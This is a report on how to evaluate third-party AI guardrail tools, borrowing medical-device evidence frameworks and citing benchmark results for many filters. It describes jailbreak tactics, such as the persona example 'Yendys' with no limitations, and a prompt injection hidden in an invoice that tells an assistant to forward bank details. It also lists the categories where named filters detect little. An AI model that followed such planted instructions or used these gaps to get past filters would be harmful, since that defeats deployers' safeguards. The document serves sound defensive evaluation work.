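# Evidence standards for third-party AI guardrail tools, modeled on medical device software

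## What are guardrail tools, and why is their evidence in doubt?

A guardrail tool is an add-on filter or detector for an AI system. It checks text, and sometimes images, against a list of things the system should not receive or produce, and flags or blocks whatever matches. Companies put guardrail tools around large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and writing assistants, to stop requests for dangerous help, harmful answers and attempts to override the model's instructions. The vendor is the organisation that makes the tool, the deployer is the one that runs it in a product, and the host model is the AI model inside that product, which often comes from a third company.

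Agent Security Index's directory *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* listed 17 tools in November 2026, 12 of them commercial or cloud services. Microsoft says its tool, Azure AI Content Safety, is intended for social networks, online shops, game platforms, and news and video sites. Most companies that use AI still seem to lack broad protection of this kind. In an early-2026 survey of 1,042 security and IT professionals, reported by TechInformed, 70% of organisations ran generative AI in live products, while 17% had broadly deployed controls such as input and output filtering. Check Point, which published the survey, sells security products and benefits if companies believe they need more protection.

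### One message through a product

Infor, a business software company, lets its customers send messages to Anthropic's model Claude. Customers can apply Amazon's guardrail tool to Claude by changing one setting. Amazon is then the vendor, Infor is the deployer, and Claude is the host model.

The input filter checks a user's message first. According to *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, the tool checks the message at the same time against every policy the deployer has switched on, which can cover harmful content, forbidden topics, personal data and banned words. If any policy matches, the tool returns a preset refusal and discards any work the host model has begun. Infor's developer guide, *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, shows a sample refusal that reads "Blocked due to policy violation." The accompanying record lists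 the category as violence, the input as the trigger, and model use as zero tokens, or word fragments.

If the message passes, the host model writes an answer, and an output filter checks the answer too, because a harmless request can lead to a harmful answer. For instance, an image generator may turn an innocent prompt into an indecent picture, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis points out in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. Output checks cost more than input checks because the deployer has already paid for the answer, and the user may have to wait for the check to finish before seeing it.

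The deployer chooses what happens after an alarm. Amazon's tool can replace the whole answer or mask only the personal data in it. IBM's OneShield runs many narrow detectors side by side and passes their findings to a "policy manager", which selects an action such as masking or warning (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *OneShield*). *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) compares four layouts: a filter on the input, a filter on the response, filters on both, and a response filter followed by a step that rewrites the offending answer. In its *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft recommends using the tool to support human reviewers rather than to fully automate decisions, because people can catch its mistakes and help users whose messages it wrongly flagged.

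The deployer also decides how sensitive the tool is. Microsoft's tool grades content at severity 0, 2, 4 or 6, and the deployer picks the grade at which blocking starts, which might be lower for a children's game than for an adult one. The tool's performance therefore depends partly on settings the vendor doesn't control. A more elaborate design also doesn't reliably improve safety. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compares a plain input filter with a design that adds a selective review of answers. When both were tuned to refuse the same share of harmless requests, the added review helped only slightly on the main test data and not consistently on data held back for a final check.

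### What vendors sell

Vendors sell these tools for three jobs. One is content moderation, which means recognising harmful requests and answers by their subject. What counts as harmful differs between products. Microsoft's standard categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, while one of Nvidia's tools uses 23 categories, including profanity, plagiarism and unauthorised advice. Two vendors that report how much "harmful content" they catch may therefore be counting different things.

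A jailbreak is a message meant to make the host model ignore its rules, and jailbreak detection looks for the tactics users try in such messages. Microsoft lists the usual ones: trying to change the rules, inserting invented conversation, giving the model a new persona, or asking for encoded answers. In one of its examples, the user tells the model that it is now a chatbot called Yendys, which has no limitations.

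In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the host model will process, such as a web page or an e-mail, so the attacker need not be the user. For example, an employee might unknowingly ask an assistant to summarise an invoice that contains an instruction to forward the company's bank details. A prompt injection detector therefore has to look for commands in material that should contain only information.

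A tool built for one of these jobs may do badly at another. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three freely downloadable guardrail tools on 13 public test sets. Averaged over the sets, the tools missed between 46% and 59% of the items they should have flagged and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the harmless ones. But four of the 13 sets consist of injected instructions, and the averages alone don't show whether a tool scored poorly because it is weak or because it was tested on a job its maker never designed it for.

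The tools also differ in how they are built. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 such systems, divides them into specialised classifiers, fairly small models trained only to detect unsafe text, and general models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, which a deployer asks whether a message is harmful. Meta's Llama Guard is the standard example of a specialised classifier. Some newer specialised tools work more like general models. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), tools such as GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Shieldstral accept a policy that the deployer writes and apply it immediately. This is convenient but complicates the evidence, because a vendor can test such a tool only with some particular policy, and the deployer will probably write a different one.

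### Add-on tools and built-in safeguards

Developers of AI models have safeguards of their own. They train a model to refuse harmful requests and, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes, may filter its inputs and outputs after release. Anthropic's well-known Constitutional Classifiers include an output classifier that scores an answer token by token as the model writes it, and stops the answer when the estimated harm crosses a threshold. This does much the same job as a guardrail tool, but Waibl and colleagues left it out of their comparison because Anthropic runs these classifiers around its own models and does not offer them for use with anyone else's.

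Amazon's tool, by contrast, works without any model from Amazon, according to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application*. The case for buying an add-on depends on this independence. The first advantage given in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is that a deployer can update, adjust and monitor a separate filter without changing the host model. DeLuca and colleagues add that safeguards inside a model may share the model's blind spots. Their argument is reasonable enough, though they work for IBM and are describing its product. But *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that fixed categories and finite sets of labelled examples limit what an external filter can catch, especially when the harm is subtle or the language is not English.

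A guardrail tool's independence from the model developer also limits the evidence about how well it works. A developer that guards its own model can test the filter and the model together, but a third-party vendor may never see the models or users of the deployers who buy its tool. Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft observe that commercial guardrail tools are often closed services that return only a decision. The buyer of such a service cannot inspect the texts used to train the tool or the tests it passed before release.

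This matters because a tool can score well on examples it was trained on. Mozilla.ai publishes software for running many guardrail tools through one interface, and its *Benchmarks & Model Cards* shows how to record the problem. The sample entry lists a score of 0.91 for deepset's prompt-injection detector on deepset's own test collection, with a warning that deepset trained the detector on that collection. A buyer without access to the training data would have only the score. Mozilla.ai's page on Amazon's tool, *Bedrock Guardrails*, has no benchmark results.

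Amazon and Microsoft both urge deployers to run their own trials, but this can be difficult. Amazon updates the models behind its tool automatically, so the tool a deployer tests in March may differ from the one running in June. Privacy commitments can also forbid anyone to read users' messages. Faulkner and colleagues note that the operator can then see what the tool decided but cannot check whether it was right. Tools with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are easier to examine. Mozilla.ai argues in *From Evaluation to Guardrails* that these tools make independent evaluation possible, whereas earlier tools were visible only through unexplained refusals. Even so, the weights do not reveal what was in the training data.

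### The basic measures

To score a tool, testers need a reference standard, the best available judgment of which items are harmful. For guardrail tools, the standard is usually human opinion, and people can disagree. Microsoft's documentation describes "you are an idiot" as harmful content that its tool should flag as hate. The operator of a rowdy sports forum might well consider that flag a false alarm.

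Suppose that a tool checks 10,000 messages, and that the reference standard marks 100 of them as harmful. The figures are invented.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the message | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Tool lets the message pass | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of harmful items that the tool flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the tool flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. (Medical papers usually report specificity instead, the share of harmless items that are not flagged, which here is 99%.) The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, also 1% in this example. Predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 of 189, or about 48%.

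A tool's predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. Artificial Analysis used two test sets with very different base rates. ToxicChat contains real messages to a public chatbot, about 7% of which are toxic. XSTest is a handmade set in which 200 of 450 prompts are unsafe. If the imaginary tool kept its 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate on both sets, about 87% of its alarms would be correct on ToxicChat and about 99% on XSTest.

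### What "99% accurate" could mean

The vendor of this imaginary tool could advertise it as "99% accurate" on at least three grounds. The tool classifies 98.9% of the 10,000 messages correctly. It lets 99% of harmless messages through. On a test set with the same mix of harmful and harmless messages as XSTest, 99% of its alarms are correct. Yet the tool still misses one harmful message in ten. A tool that never flagged anything would classify slightly more of the 10,000 messages correctly, because 99% of them are harmless.

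Real claims can be misread in a similar way. Amazon's "up to 99%" figure is for a tool that checks whether answers are correct, while its figure for the harmful content its filters block is "up to 88%". A buyer who remembered only the larger number could overestimate how much harmful content the filters block.

Naming the measure helps, but Mozilla.ai treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same measure, dataset version, rule for turning labels into "harmful" and "harmless", method of setting the threshold and test software. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, the filter gave much higher harmfulness scores to the prompts in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, than to the unsafe prompts in XSTest. A threshold that looks highly effective on AdvBench may therefore protect less well against other harmful prompts. The study's main result is the share of harmful prompts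 that received an answer, but some of those answers may be harmless, such as polite refusals or useless advice.

Artificial Analysis writes that there is "no common standard" for evaluating guardrail models. It ran its own comparison in partnership with Nvidia, whose tools were among those tested. Waibl and colleagues conclude that buyers have no reliable basis for comparison. The neighbouring field of fraud detection has similar gaps in its evidence. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. None had clean figures for the time or money each decision takes, or evidence that the models' stated confidence matches how often they are right. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that how well AI safeguards in general prevent harm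 is often uncertain, and varies over time and between applications.

Medical regulators deal with a comparable problem when a company sells software that detects disease. They start from the intended-use statement, in which the maker sets down what the tool detects, for whom, in what setting and with what role in the decision, and they ask separate questions about it. Applied to guardrail tools, the questions are these:

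- Analytical validity: does the tool turn its input into the output that its specification promises, accurately and repeatably?
- Validity in use (clinical validity in medicine): do its alarms track real harm among the stated users and in the stated setting?
- Outcome evidence (clinical utility in medicine): does adding the tool change what happens to people?
- Post-market surveillance: does the tool keep working after the sale, and would anyone find out if it stopped?

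## How do medical device regulators divide the evidence for software?

Medical regulators' questions about software come mainly from *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017, document N41). Its publisher, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), is a voluntary group of regulators that tries to align national rules. N41 covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device, such as an app that looks for signs of cancer in photographs of skin. It does not cover the program that drives an insulin pump.

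Each regulator decides how much of N41 to adopt, since it is not law. According to IMDRF (2025), eight jurisdictions, including China, the EU and the US, had implemented it by September 2025, and five more had partly done so. The US Food and Drug Administration had issued the same text as guidance, *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017), which it withdrew in January 2026.

In N41, the regulators put three questions to the maker:

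- Valid clinical association: does the output have a well-founded connection with the medical condition in question?
- Analytical validation: does the software turn its input into accurate and reliable output?
- Clinical validation: does using that output achieve the maker's purpose, among the patients in question and in the course of real care?

The regulators expect an answer to all three for every product, however low its risk.

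### The intended-use statement

A maker must define what the product is for before answering any of these questions. For example, a wristwatch could sense the wearer's pulse by shining light into the skin. An app on the watch could then send a notification when the pulse is irregular in a way that suggests atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke.

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (N81, 2025) lists seven elements of an intended-use statement: the medical purpose, the disease or condition, the patients, the users, the setting, when the device should not be used, and the software's inputs and outputs and where they fit in the course of care. A statement for the watch app might read: "The app analyses pulse readings from a wristwatch and notifies the wearer of patterns that suggest atrial fibrillation.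 It is for home use by adults over 50 with no known rhythm disorder. People with pacemakers should not use it. A doctor should confirm any notification with an electrocardiogram before starting treatment."

Each phrase limits what the maker has to prove. Without "over 50", the maker would need evidence for adults of every age. The setting matters just as much, because IMDRF treats otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts. The same app would need a separate evaluation for use on a hospital heart ward. By this logic, a guardrail tool sold for use in both a bank and a children's game would be two products, even if the code were the same.

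IMDRF's draft *Clinical Evidence for IVD Medical Devices* (N91, 2026) lists promotional and sales material, alongside the label and the instructions, as places where the intended use appears. This makes it harder for a maker to defend stating a narrow use in the manual and a broad one in the advertising.

### The three questions, applied to the watch

To establish a valid clinical association, the maker has to show that the kind of irregular pulse the app flags is associated with atrial fibrillation. The maker can use existing evidence, such as published research or a professional society's guidelines. If there isn't enough, it can reanalyse old data or run a clinical trial. Doctors have long known that atrial fibrillation makes the pulse irregular, so a literature review would probably be enough. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of member state representatives, gives a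 similar example in its *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020). Software that detects irregular rhythms from a digital stethoscope needs evidence that links abnormal heart sounds to those rhythms.

The association can hold for one claim about a product and fail for another. MDCG describes an app that uses a motion sensor and a microphone to judge sleep quality, and also estimates whether a breathing machine will help a patient with sleep apnoea. Researchers have established that sleep quality affects general well-being, but not that it predicts success with the machine, so the maker has to supply that evidence, in this case with a study of data from earlier patients. The watch maker would also have to supply evidence if it claimed that its app could tell which wearers would benefit from blood thinners.

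In analytical validation, the maker shows that the software meets its specification and that the specification suits the users and the intended use. Evidence can come from ordinary software testing, curated databases or existing patient data. For the watch app, engineers could play back stored pulse recordings whose rhythms cardiologists have already identified. They would check that the app labels the recordings correctly and gives the same answer each time, and measure how much a loose strap or a moving arm affects its results. MDCG's longer list of technical characteristics also includes the absence of unacceptable security weaknesses, which matters more for guardrail tools because some users try to fool them.

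An app can pass these tests and still work poorly in everyday use, so the regulators also require clinical validation. The maker has to test the product in the target population and for the stated use. For example, several thousand people over 50 might wear the watch at home along with a medical heart monitor so that researchers could compare the readings. The FDA edition of N41 lists measures for this stage that include sensitivity, specificity, predictive value, the "number needed to treat" (how many people doctors must treat for one to benefit) and how well users cope with the software.

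As with guardrail tools, predictive value depends on the base rate. If the app notified 95% of wearers with atrial fibrillation and 2% of those without it (the figures are invented), about 92% of its notifications would be correct at a heart clinic where 20% of patients have the disorder. Only about 32% would be correct among ordinary wearers, 1% of whom have it. IMDRF warns in N91 that predictive value "is not an intrinsic property of the test".

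The maker doesn't always need a new study. It can use existing data from studies with the same intended use, or from studies with a different one if it can justify the extrapolation. The second option is weak because N41 does not specify what makes a justification adequate, and a maker with clinic data has an interest in concluding that clinic patients resemble people outside the clinic.

### When the evidence is missing

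Under the FDA edition of N41, a maker who cannot answer one of the questions can keep analysing data, change the software, change the condition linked to the output, or change the intended use to one that the available evidence supports. A watch maker whose study included nobody under 50 can restrict the app to people over 50. A maker who can't show that the flagged patterns indicate atrial fibrillation might claim only that the app detects an irregular pulse.

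In N91, IMDRF lets the maker either gather more data or amend the intended use to match the data it has. This may be the most useful idea in the scheme for guardrail vendors, because a vendor with little evidence could still make an honest, narrow claim. A vendor that had tested its filter only on English messages could say that it works on English messages. But a narrow claim doesn't stop a 25-year-old from putting on the watch, or a deployer from using the English filter with Spanish speakers.

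### Different names for the same evidence

Regulators and researchers use different words for nearly the same things, and sometimes they use the same word to mean different things. European law has one set of terms for medical devices in general and another for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on specimens from the body, such as blood. MDCG maps both sets onto N41. A third set comes from ACCE, a scheme for evaluating genetic tests that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sponsored in the early 2000s. ACCE stands for analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and ethical, legal and social implications.

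| What the maker has to show | N41 | European guidance | ACCE | Guardrail counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output has a real connection with the condition | Valid clinical association | Valid clinical association (devices); scientific validity (in vitro tests) | No heading of its own | No common name |
| The software produces the right output from its input | Analytical validation | Technical performance (devices); analytical performance (in vitro tests) | Analytic validity | Analytical validity |
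| The output tracks the condition in the intended patients | Clinical validation | Clinical performance | Clinical validity | Validity in use |
| Using the software improves health | Clinical validation | Clinical benefit | Clinical utility | Outcome evidence |

The last two rows are the most difficult. In ACCE, clinical validity means how well a test identifies or predicts a disorder, and clinical utility means whether using the test leaves patients better off. A test that accurately predicts an untreatable disease can have clinical validity without clinical utility. IMDRF's N41 has no separate heading for utility but includes it in clinical validation, where "clinically meaningful" output means output with a positive impact on the health of a person or a population.

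The definition also counts outcomes "related to the function" of the software, including diagnosis. This can be read to mean that a correct diagnosis is already a good outcome, so the watch maker might need only a study of sensitivity and specificity, rather than evidence that wearers suffer fewer strokes. MDCG openly accepts this reading for much software, reasoning that the benefit may lie in accurate information, since the patient's final outcome depends on what further tests and treatments are available.

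The milder reading has some merit, because the watch maker has no control over whether a wearer sees a doctor or what the doctor prescribes, and a study of strokes would have to be very large and run for years. But that reading can leave everyone ignorant of whether the product does any good. Notifications might lead to earlier treatment, or to worry and unnecessary appointments, and a study of accuracy alone could not show which. European law adds to the confusion because its definition of "clinical performance" includes leading to a benefit for patients for devices in general, but requires only results that correlate with a condition for in vitro tests.

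A claim that a product is "clinically validated" could therefore mean that its alarms are accurate or that patients do better with it. For guardrail tools, it seems wiser to follow ACCE and separate validity in use from outcome evidence, so that a vendor cannot present evidence of validity as proof of better outcomes.

People who borrow from medicine often shorten the scheme to analytical validity, clinical validity and surveillance after sale, which leaves out valid clinical association. The omission is understandable, because in medicine that association is often already textbook knowledge. For example, MDCG considers the association established without gaps for software that finds organs in CT scans, since the normal shape and size of organs are well known.

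Guardrail vendors have no such textbook. A jailbreak detector might perfectly recognise requests that the model adopt a new persona, but novelists and language teachers make these requests too, so someone has to show how closely they are linked to harm. If the link is weak, a more accurate detector would mostly be better at finding persona requests, not harmful ones. The vendor therefore needs to address this before it reports an accuracy figure, or at least state that it is assuming the answer.

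### How much evidence is enough

The regulators want more rigorous evidence for riskier software. N41 uses the risk categories from an earlier IMDRF document, *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), known as N12. N12 sorts software into four categories, with IV the highest risk, based on how serious the patient's condition is and what role the software's output plays in the decision.

| Condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
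|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. It is serious if accuracy matters for avoiding unnecessary interventions, or if timely treatment can limit lasting damage, but in either case a delay of minutes does not usually matter. Output that treats or diagnoses leads to immediate or near-term action. Output that drives care guides the next test or treatment, for example by identifying early signs of disease, and output that informs care does not lead to immediate or near-term action.

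The watch app shows how much a product's category can depend on wording. Atrial fibrillation looks like a serious condition in this sense, and a notification that sends the wearer to a doctor for an electrocardiogram seems to drive care, so the app would belong in category II. But IMDRF adds that software for a serious situation should count as software for a critical one if lay people use it without support from specialised professionals. If the wearer has no such support, the app moves up to III. If the maker also writes that the app "detects" atrial fibrillation, it may reach IV, because IMDRF lists detecting a disease with sensors under diagnosis and identifying its early signs under driving care. The difference between the two is small, and a maker would naturally prefer the cheaper classification.

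A simple rule and a neural network that do the same job for the same patients belong in the same category, because the category does not depend on how the software works internally. It makes sense to treat guardrail tools the same way, since what matters for them is also what happens after an alarm and how bad a mistake would be. A filter that blocks messages on its own plays a larger role than one that passes them to a human reviewer, and missing a message about self-harm is worse than missing a swear word. IMDRF offers the categories as a common vocabulary, not as legal classes, and each country has its own classification rules.

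### From real-world data back to the claims

Under N41, the maker keeps gathering evidence after the product goes on sale. It collects complaints, safety data, new research and user feedback, and compares the product's performance with the original results. This may show that the product is better or worse than the maker thought. If the data support a change, the maker updates the clinical evaluation and writes a new intended-use statement, and the cycle begins again. If the new statement moves the product into a different risk category, the maker also has to reconsider how much independent review the evidence needs.

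Suppose the watch app sends many false notifications to people who have harmless extra heartbeats. The maker could improve the software, add a warning or exclude these people from the statement. Suppose instead that many wearers under 50 have ignored the restriction and the app seems to work well for them. The maker has a reason to investigate but can't yet claim that the app works for this group. The FDA edition of N41 cautions that data from ordinary use may not be enough to support a changed statement, so the maker might need a proper study of younger wearers.

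The regulators call this process "continuous learning", meaning that the maker learns, not that the software keeps training itself. They also suggest that the software should gather the data with as little burden as possible and without relying on users to report problems.

MDCG also says that the maker should consider revalidating clinical performance at each new release and, if it decides not to, should record the reason in the technical documentation. Under a similar rule, each automatic update to Amazon's guardrail tool would come with either new test results or a written explanation of why none were necessary.

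### What the drafts of 2026 add

IMDRF wrote N41 before today's general-purpose language models existed, and two drafts from 2026 deal more directly with AI. N91, which covers in vitro diagnostics, keeps the three-part division but extends the first part. For example, if an AI system replaces a pathologist who looked for cancer cells, the maker may also have to establish the scientific validity of using AI for that task, even though biologists already know well what cancer cells look like.

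N91 also covers software that finds patterns even trained experts cannot see. If nobody can say exactly what the software measures, nobody can check the measurement directly, so IMDRF recommends putting more weight on clinical results such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive value. Many guardrail tools have a similar problem because no one can fully inspect what a trained filter has learned to treat as harmful. Relying on results may work less well for these tools, though, because a vendor rarely finds out what a user did with an answer, whereas a patient's later illness can eventually show whether a diagnosis was right.

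In N91, IMDRF generally wants makers to test analytical performance on human specimens, but it allows contrived samples when real ones are scarce, if the maker justifies them and shows that they have comparable characteristics. Guardrail vendors often test on prompts that researchers wrote for the purpose. Under an equivalent rule, they would have to show that these prompts resemble real prompts from users and attackers.

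AI systems can also give slightly different outputs each time. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop on this and related problems in February 2026. According to its report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, participants thought that reproducibility need not mean identical numbers on every run, as long as the clinical interpretation stays the same under equivalent conditions. The report is not official policy, but the distinction is useful. A guardrail tool whose risk score varies between 0.91 and 0.93 is reproducible for practical purposes if blocking starts at 0.5, but not if it starts at 0.92. The MHRA also adds "state of the art", which compares a product with the best current practice, as a fourth heading alongside the usual three.

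The second draft, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (N93, 2026), separates testing a model from evaluating the device that contains it. To test the model, the maker uses data from outside the training set and checks the model's performance under noise, unusual inputs and deliberate attacks. Evaluating the device also involves its users and their working routine. One method is a silent trial, in which the software runs on real cases but clinicians do not see its output, so the maker can study it without affecting care. A deployer could test a guardrail tool the same way by letting it record alarms for a few weeks without blocking anything.

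N93 similarly distinguishes monitoring from real-world performance evaluation after a device is sold. Monitoring is continuous and often automatic, and consists of logging, alerting and handling incidents. Real-world performance evaluation uses the monitoring data in structured studies of specific questions. In IMDRF's example, monitoring shows a model working as expected, but clinicians frequently override its output, and only a study of how people use the device would explain why. The maker is legally responsible for monitoring but, according to the draft, may depend on the hospital for much of the data. Guardrail vendors depend on deployers in the same way, but no legal duty pushes the two sides to cooperate.

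A maker that builds a medical device on someone else's general-purpose model, such as a large language model, often knows little about how that model was made. The IMDRF draft advises such makers to put risk controls in place, "such as human oversight and guardrails". A guardrail tool could become part of the safety case for a medical device, but the advice does not specify what evidence the guardrail itself would need.

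## Does the tool detect what it says it detects, and do so reliably?

There is no settled way to test a guardrail tool's analytical validity, but a protocol along medical lines might ask the tester to:

1. Write down what the tool should flag, in enough detail that two people would label the same message the same way.
2. Record the version, settings and alarm threshold, and keep them fixed throughout.
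3. Use test items that are new to both the vendor and the tool.
4. Include near misses, which look like attacks but are harmless, and blank items with no content at all.
5. Run the test several times, and count the items on which the tool gives no usable verdict.
6. Report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, each with an interval that reflects the number of items.
7. Check whether the tool's confidence scores match how often it is right.
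8. Measure how long the tool takes on short and long messages.

Skipping some of these steps can change a score by tens of percentage points.

### Fixing what is under test

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety detected only 52.9% of the harmful requests in BELLS-O, the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues. Its detection rate was at least 90% for hate speech, sexual content and self-harm, but 13% for privacy violations and 7% for cybercrime. The low average comes largely from harms that the tool does not claim to cover, since its standard categories don't include privacy violations or cybercrime. Judging whether 52.9% is a failure would require a written specification. The testers also ran the tool only once, and they treat the figures as indicative.

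Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, show what a detailed specification could look like. They collected more than 150 published policies from eight fields, such as finance, law and education, and extracted over 1,000 specific rules. Language models then wrote messages that break a given rule, each paired with a harmless message on the same topic that follows it. A vendor can use this kind of test to check which of its claims about its tool are true. Amazon's tool caught 79.7% of the rule-breaking messages in cybersecurity but only 33.1% in law.

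A newer version of a tool can also be worse at detecting some kinds of content. Between versions 2 and 4 of Meta's Llama Guard, the detection rate rose from 36.3% to 54.8% on private messages in social media, but fell from 53.4% to 3.8% on messages that break rules drawn from the EU's AI Act. A vendor that reused version 2's test results for version 4 would greatly overstate how well it detects this second kind of message.

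A tool's detection rate can also depend heavily on its settings. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. The testers counted this label as an alarm, and the larger version of Qwen3Guard detected 94.9% of the harmful requests in the BELLS-O benchmark. It would have detected 82.3% if they had not.

A tester may not be able to hold a tool's version fixed when it runs on the vendor's servers. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run about six months earlier. The false-alarm rate of Lakera Guard, a commercial tool, had risen from 16.0% to 20.3% on ordinary requests, probably because the vendor had updated it. The detection rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had fallen by 4.3 points for reasons the team could not identify, and they warn that "a pinned model identifier does not pin the serving stack". One tool gained nine points mostly because the testers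 had changed how their own software converted its replies into verdicts, so the record should also include the test software.

### BELLS-O: 33 systems on the same items

BELLS-O, published in June 2026, follows much of this protocol. It tests 33 systems from 17 developers, some specialised guardrail tools and others general models. None of its authors works for a guardrail vendor.

Waibl and colleagues tested the detection of harmful requests with 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones. They wrote 300 of the harmful prompts by hand, took 420 from public datasets and had a language model write the other 380. Two authors had to approve every prompt as clearly harmful or clearly harmless. To test the detection of harmful answers, the team had a language model respond to all the prompts except those for hate speech, producing 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless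 prompt-answer pairs. One author checked a fifth of the harmful pairs and all the harmless ones.

The jailbreak tests used 6,406 prompts in the form of a jailbreak, made from 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They also used two public collections and a second set of 9,069 prompts, made from only ten harmful requests and one harmless one. The prompt injection tests used two more public collections. The table shows some of the leading scores.

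| Task | System | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B (guardrail tool) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| | gpt-oss-120b (general model) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| | Ministral 3B (general model) | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 |
| Harmful answers | Ministral 3B (general model) | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 |
| | Qwen3Guard 8B (guardrail tool) | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 |
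| | GPT-5.2 (general model) | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard (guardrail tool) | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 |
| | GPT-5.2 (general model) | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard (guardrail tool) | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 |
| | PIGuard (guardrail tool) | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 |

The best guardrail tools and the best general models were about equally good at detecting harmful requests and answers, with no statistically significant differences between them. The guardrail tools were faster, but their detection rates varied greatly. Google's small ShieldGemma detected only 18.3% of the harmful requests.

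General models did better than specialised tools on jailbreaks, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. On prompt injection, two specialised tools led, and no general model detected more than 69.2%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the general models, since the testers asked them whether a text was harmful, not whether it contained a planted instruction. The instructions also affected results on ordinary requests, where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified ten percentage points more correctly when given longer instructions than those used for the main results.

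BELLS-O leaves out borderline content on purpose, so its false-alarm rates apply only to clearly harmless messages. Waibl and colleagues expect borderline content to raise those rates for both kinds of system. BELLS-O also includes no real traffic or multi-turn attacks, and its content moderation prompts are short and almost entirely in English. No independent raters checked the labels. A high score in BELLS-O means that a tool handles clear cases well, which is probably the least a buyer would expect.

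### Near misses and blanks

A laboratory test cross-reacts when it responds to something that resembles its target. For example, some urine tests for amphetamines also react to a common decongestant. Laboratories check for this by testing similar substances, and guardrail testers can do the same with inputs that resemble what the tool should detect but aren't examples of it.

Lakera Guard detected 95.3% of the jailbreaks in BELLS-O, more than any other system, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak. It seems to respond more to the form of a message than to what the user wants. A buyer who saw only the detection rate might conclude that it was the best jailbreak detector available.

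The 81.9% is the average of the rates on three sets, which were 53.6%, 95.9% and 96.2%. The harmless prompts in the set with 95.9% are all variations on a single sentence, so I would not put much weight on the exact average, but even the lowest rate is high.

A better objection would be that Waibl and colleagues test for harmful intent, so they count a harmless request as harmless whatever its form. If the vendor specified only that the tool detects attempts to get around a model's rules, many of these alarms might be correct. The vendor could reasonably ask the tester to relabel the items, and the false-alarm rate would fall. But the detection rate would have to be measured against the same specification, so the vendor could no longer present it as the share of harmful requests caught.

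*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems that can check images, sound and video as well as text. Its near misses paired harmless pictures, recordings and clips with wording that is common in attacks. One guardrail tool, MultiGuard, let through about 96% of ordinary harmless material but flagged 84% of the near misses with pictures, 68% with video and 59% with sound. Testers who used only ordinary harmless items would have missed this problem almost entirely.

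They also ran blanks, as a laboratory might run a sample of pure water. In one set, they replaced the whole text of each message with a meaningless placeholder, and MultiGuard flagged 90% of these messages. Its average detection score on jailbreaks, about 95%, was the highest of all 15 systems, but a tool that flags meaningless text will also catch many attacks. Another tool, OmniGuard-7B, flagged at most 2% of the blanks in any set and at most 8% of the near misses, but its average detection score on jailbreaks was only about 61%.

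### Items the tool has not seen

Benchmark contamination occurs when a tool's training data includes test items or close variants of them, as with deepset's detector. Waibl and colleagues found a less obvious form of it in their first run. Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, detected about 97% of the harmful requests and won by a wide margin. They found this suspicious because another Mistral model had written the 380 synthetic prompts. Language models leave statistical traces in their writing, and a related model can apparently detect them.

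To correct this, they trained a model from a different family to rewrite the synthetic prompts in a style closer to human writing. Ministral's score dropped from 97% to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. The drop means that Ministral missed roughly 33 more of the 1,100 harmful prompts, of which they had rewritten only 380. In the final data, Mistral's models no longer had an unusual advantage on the synthetic prompts.

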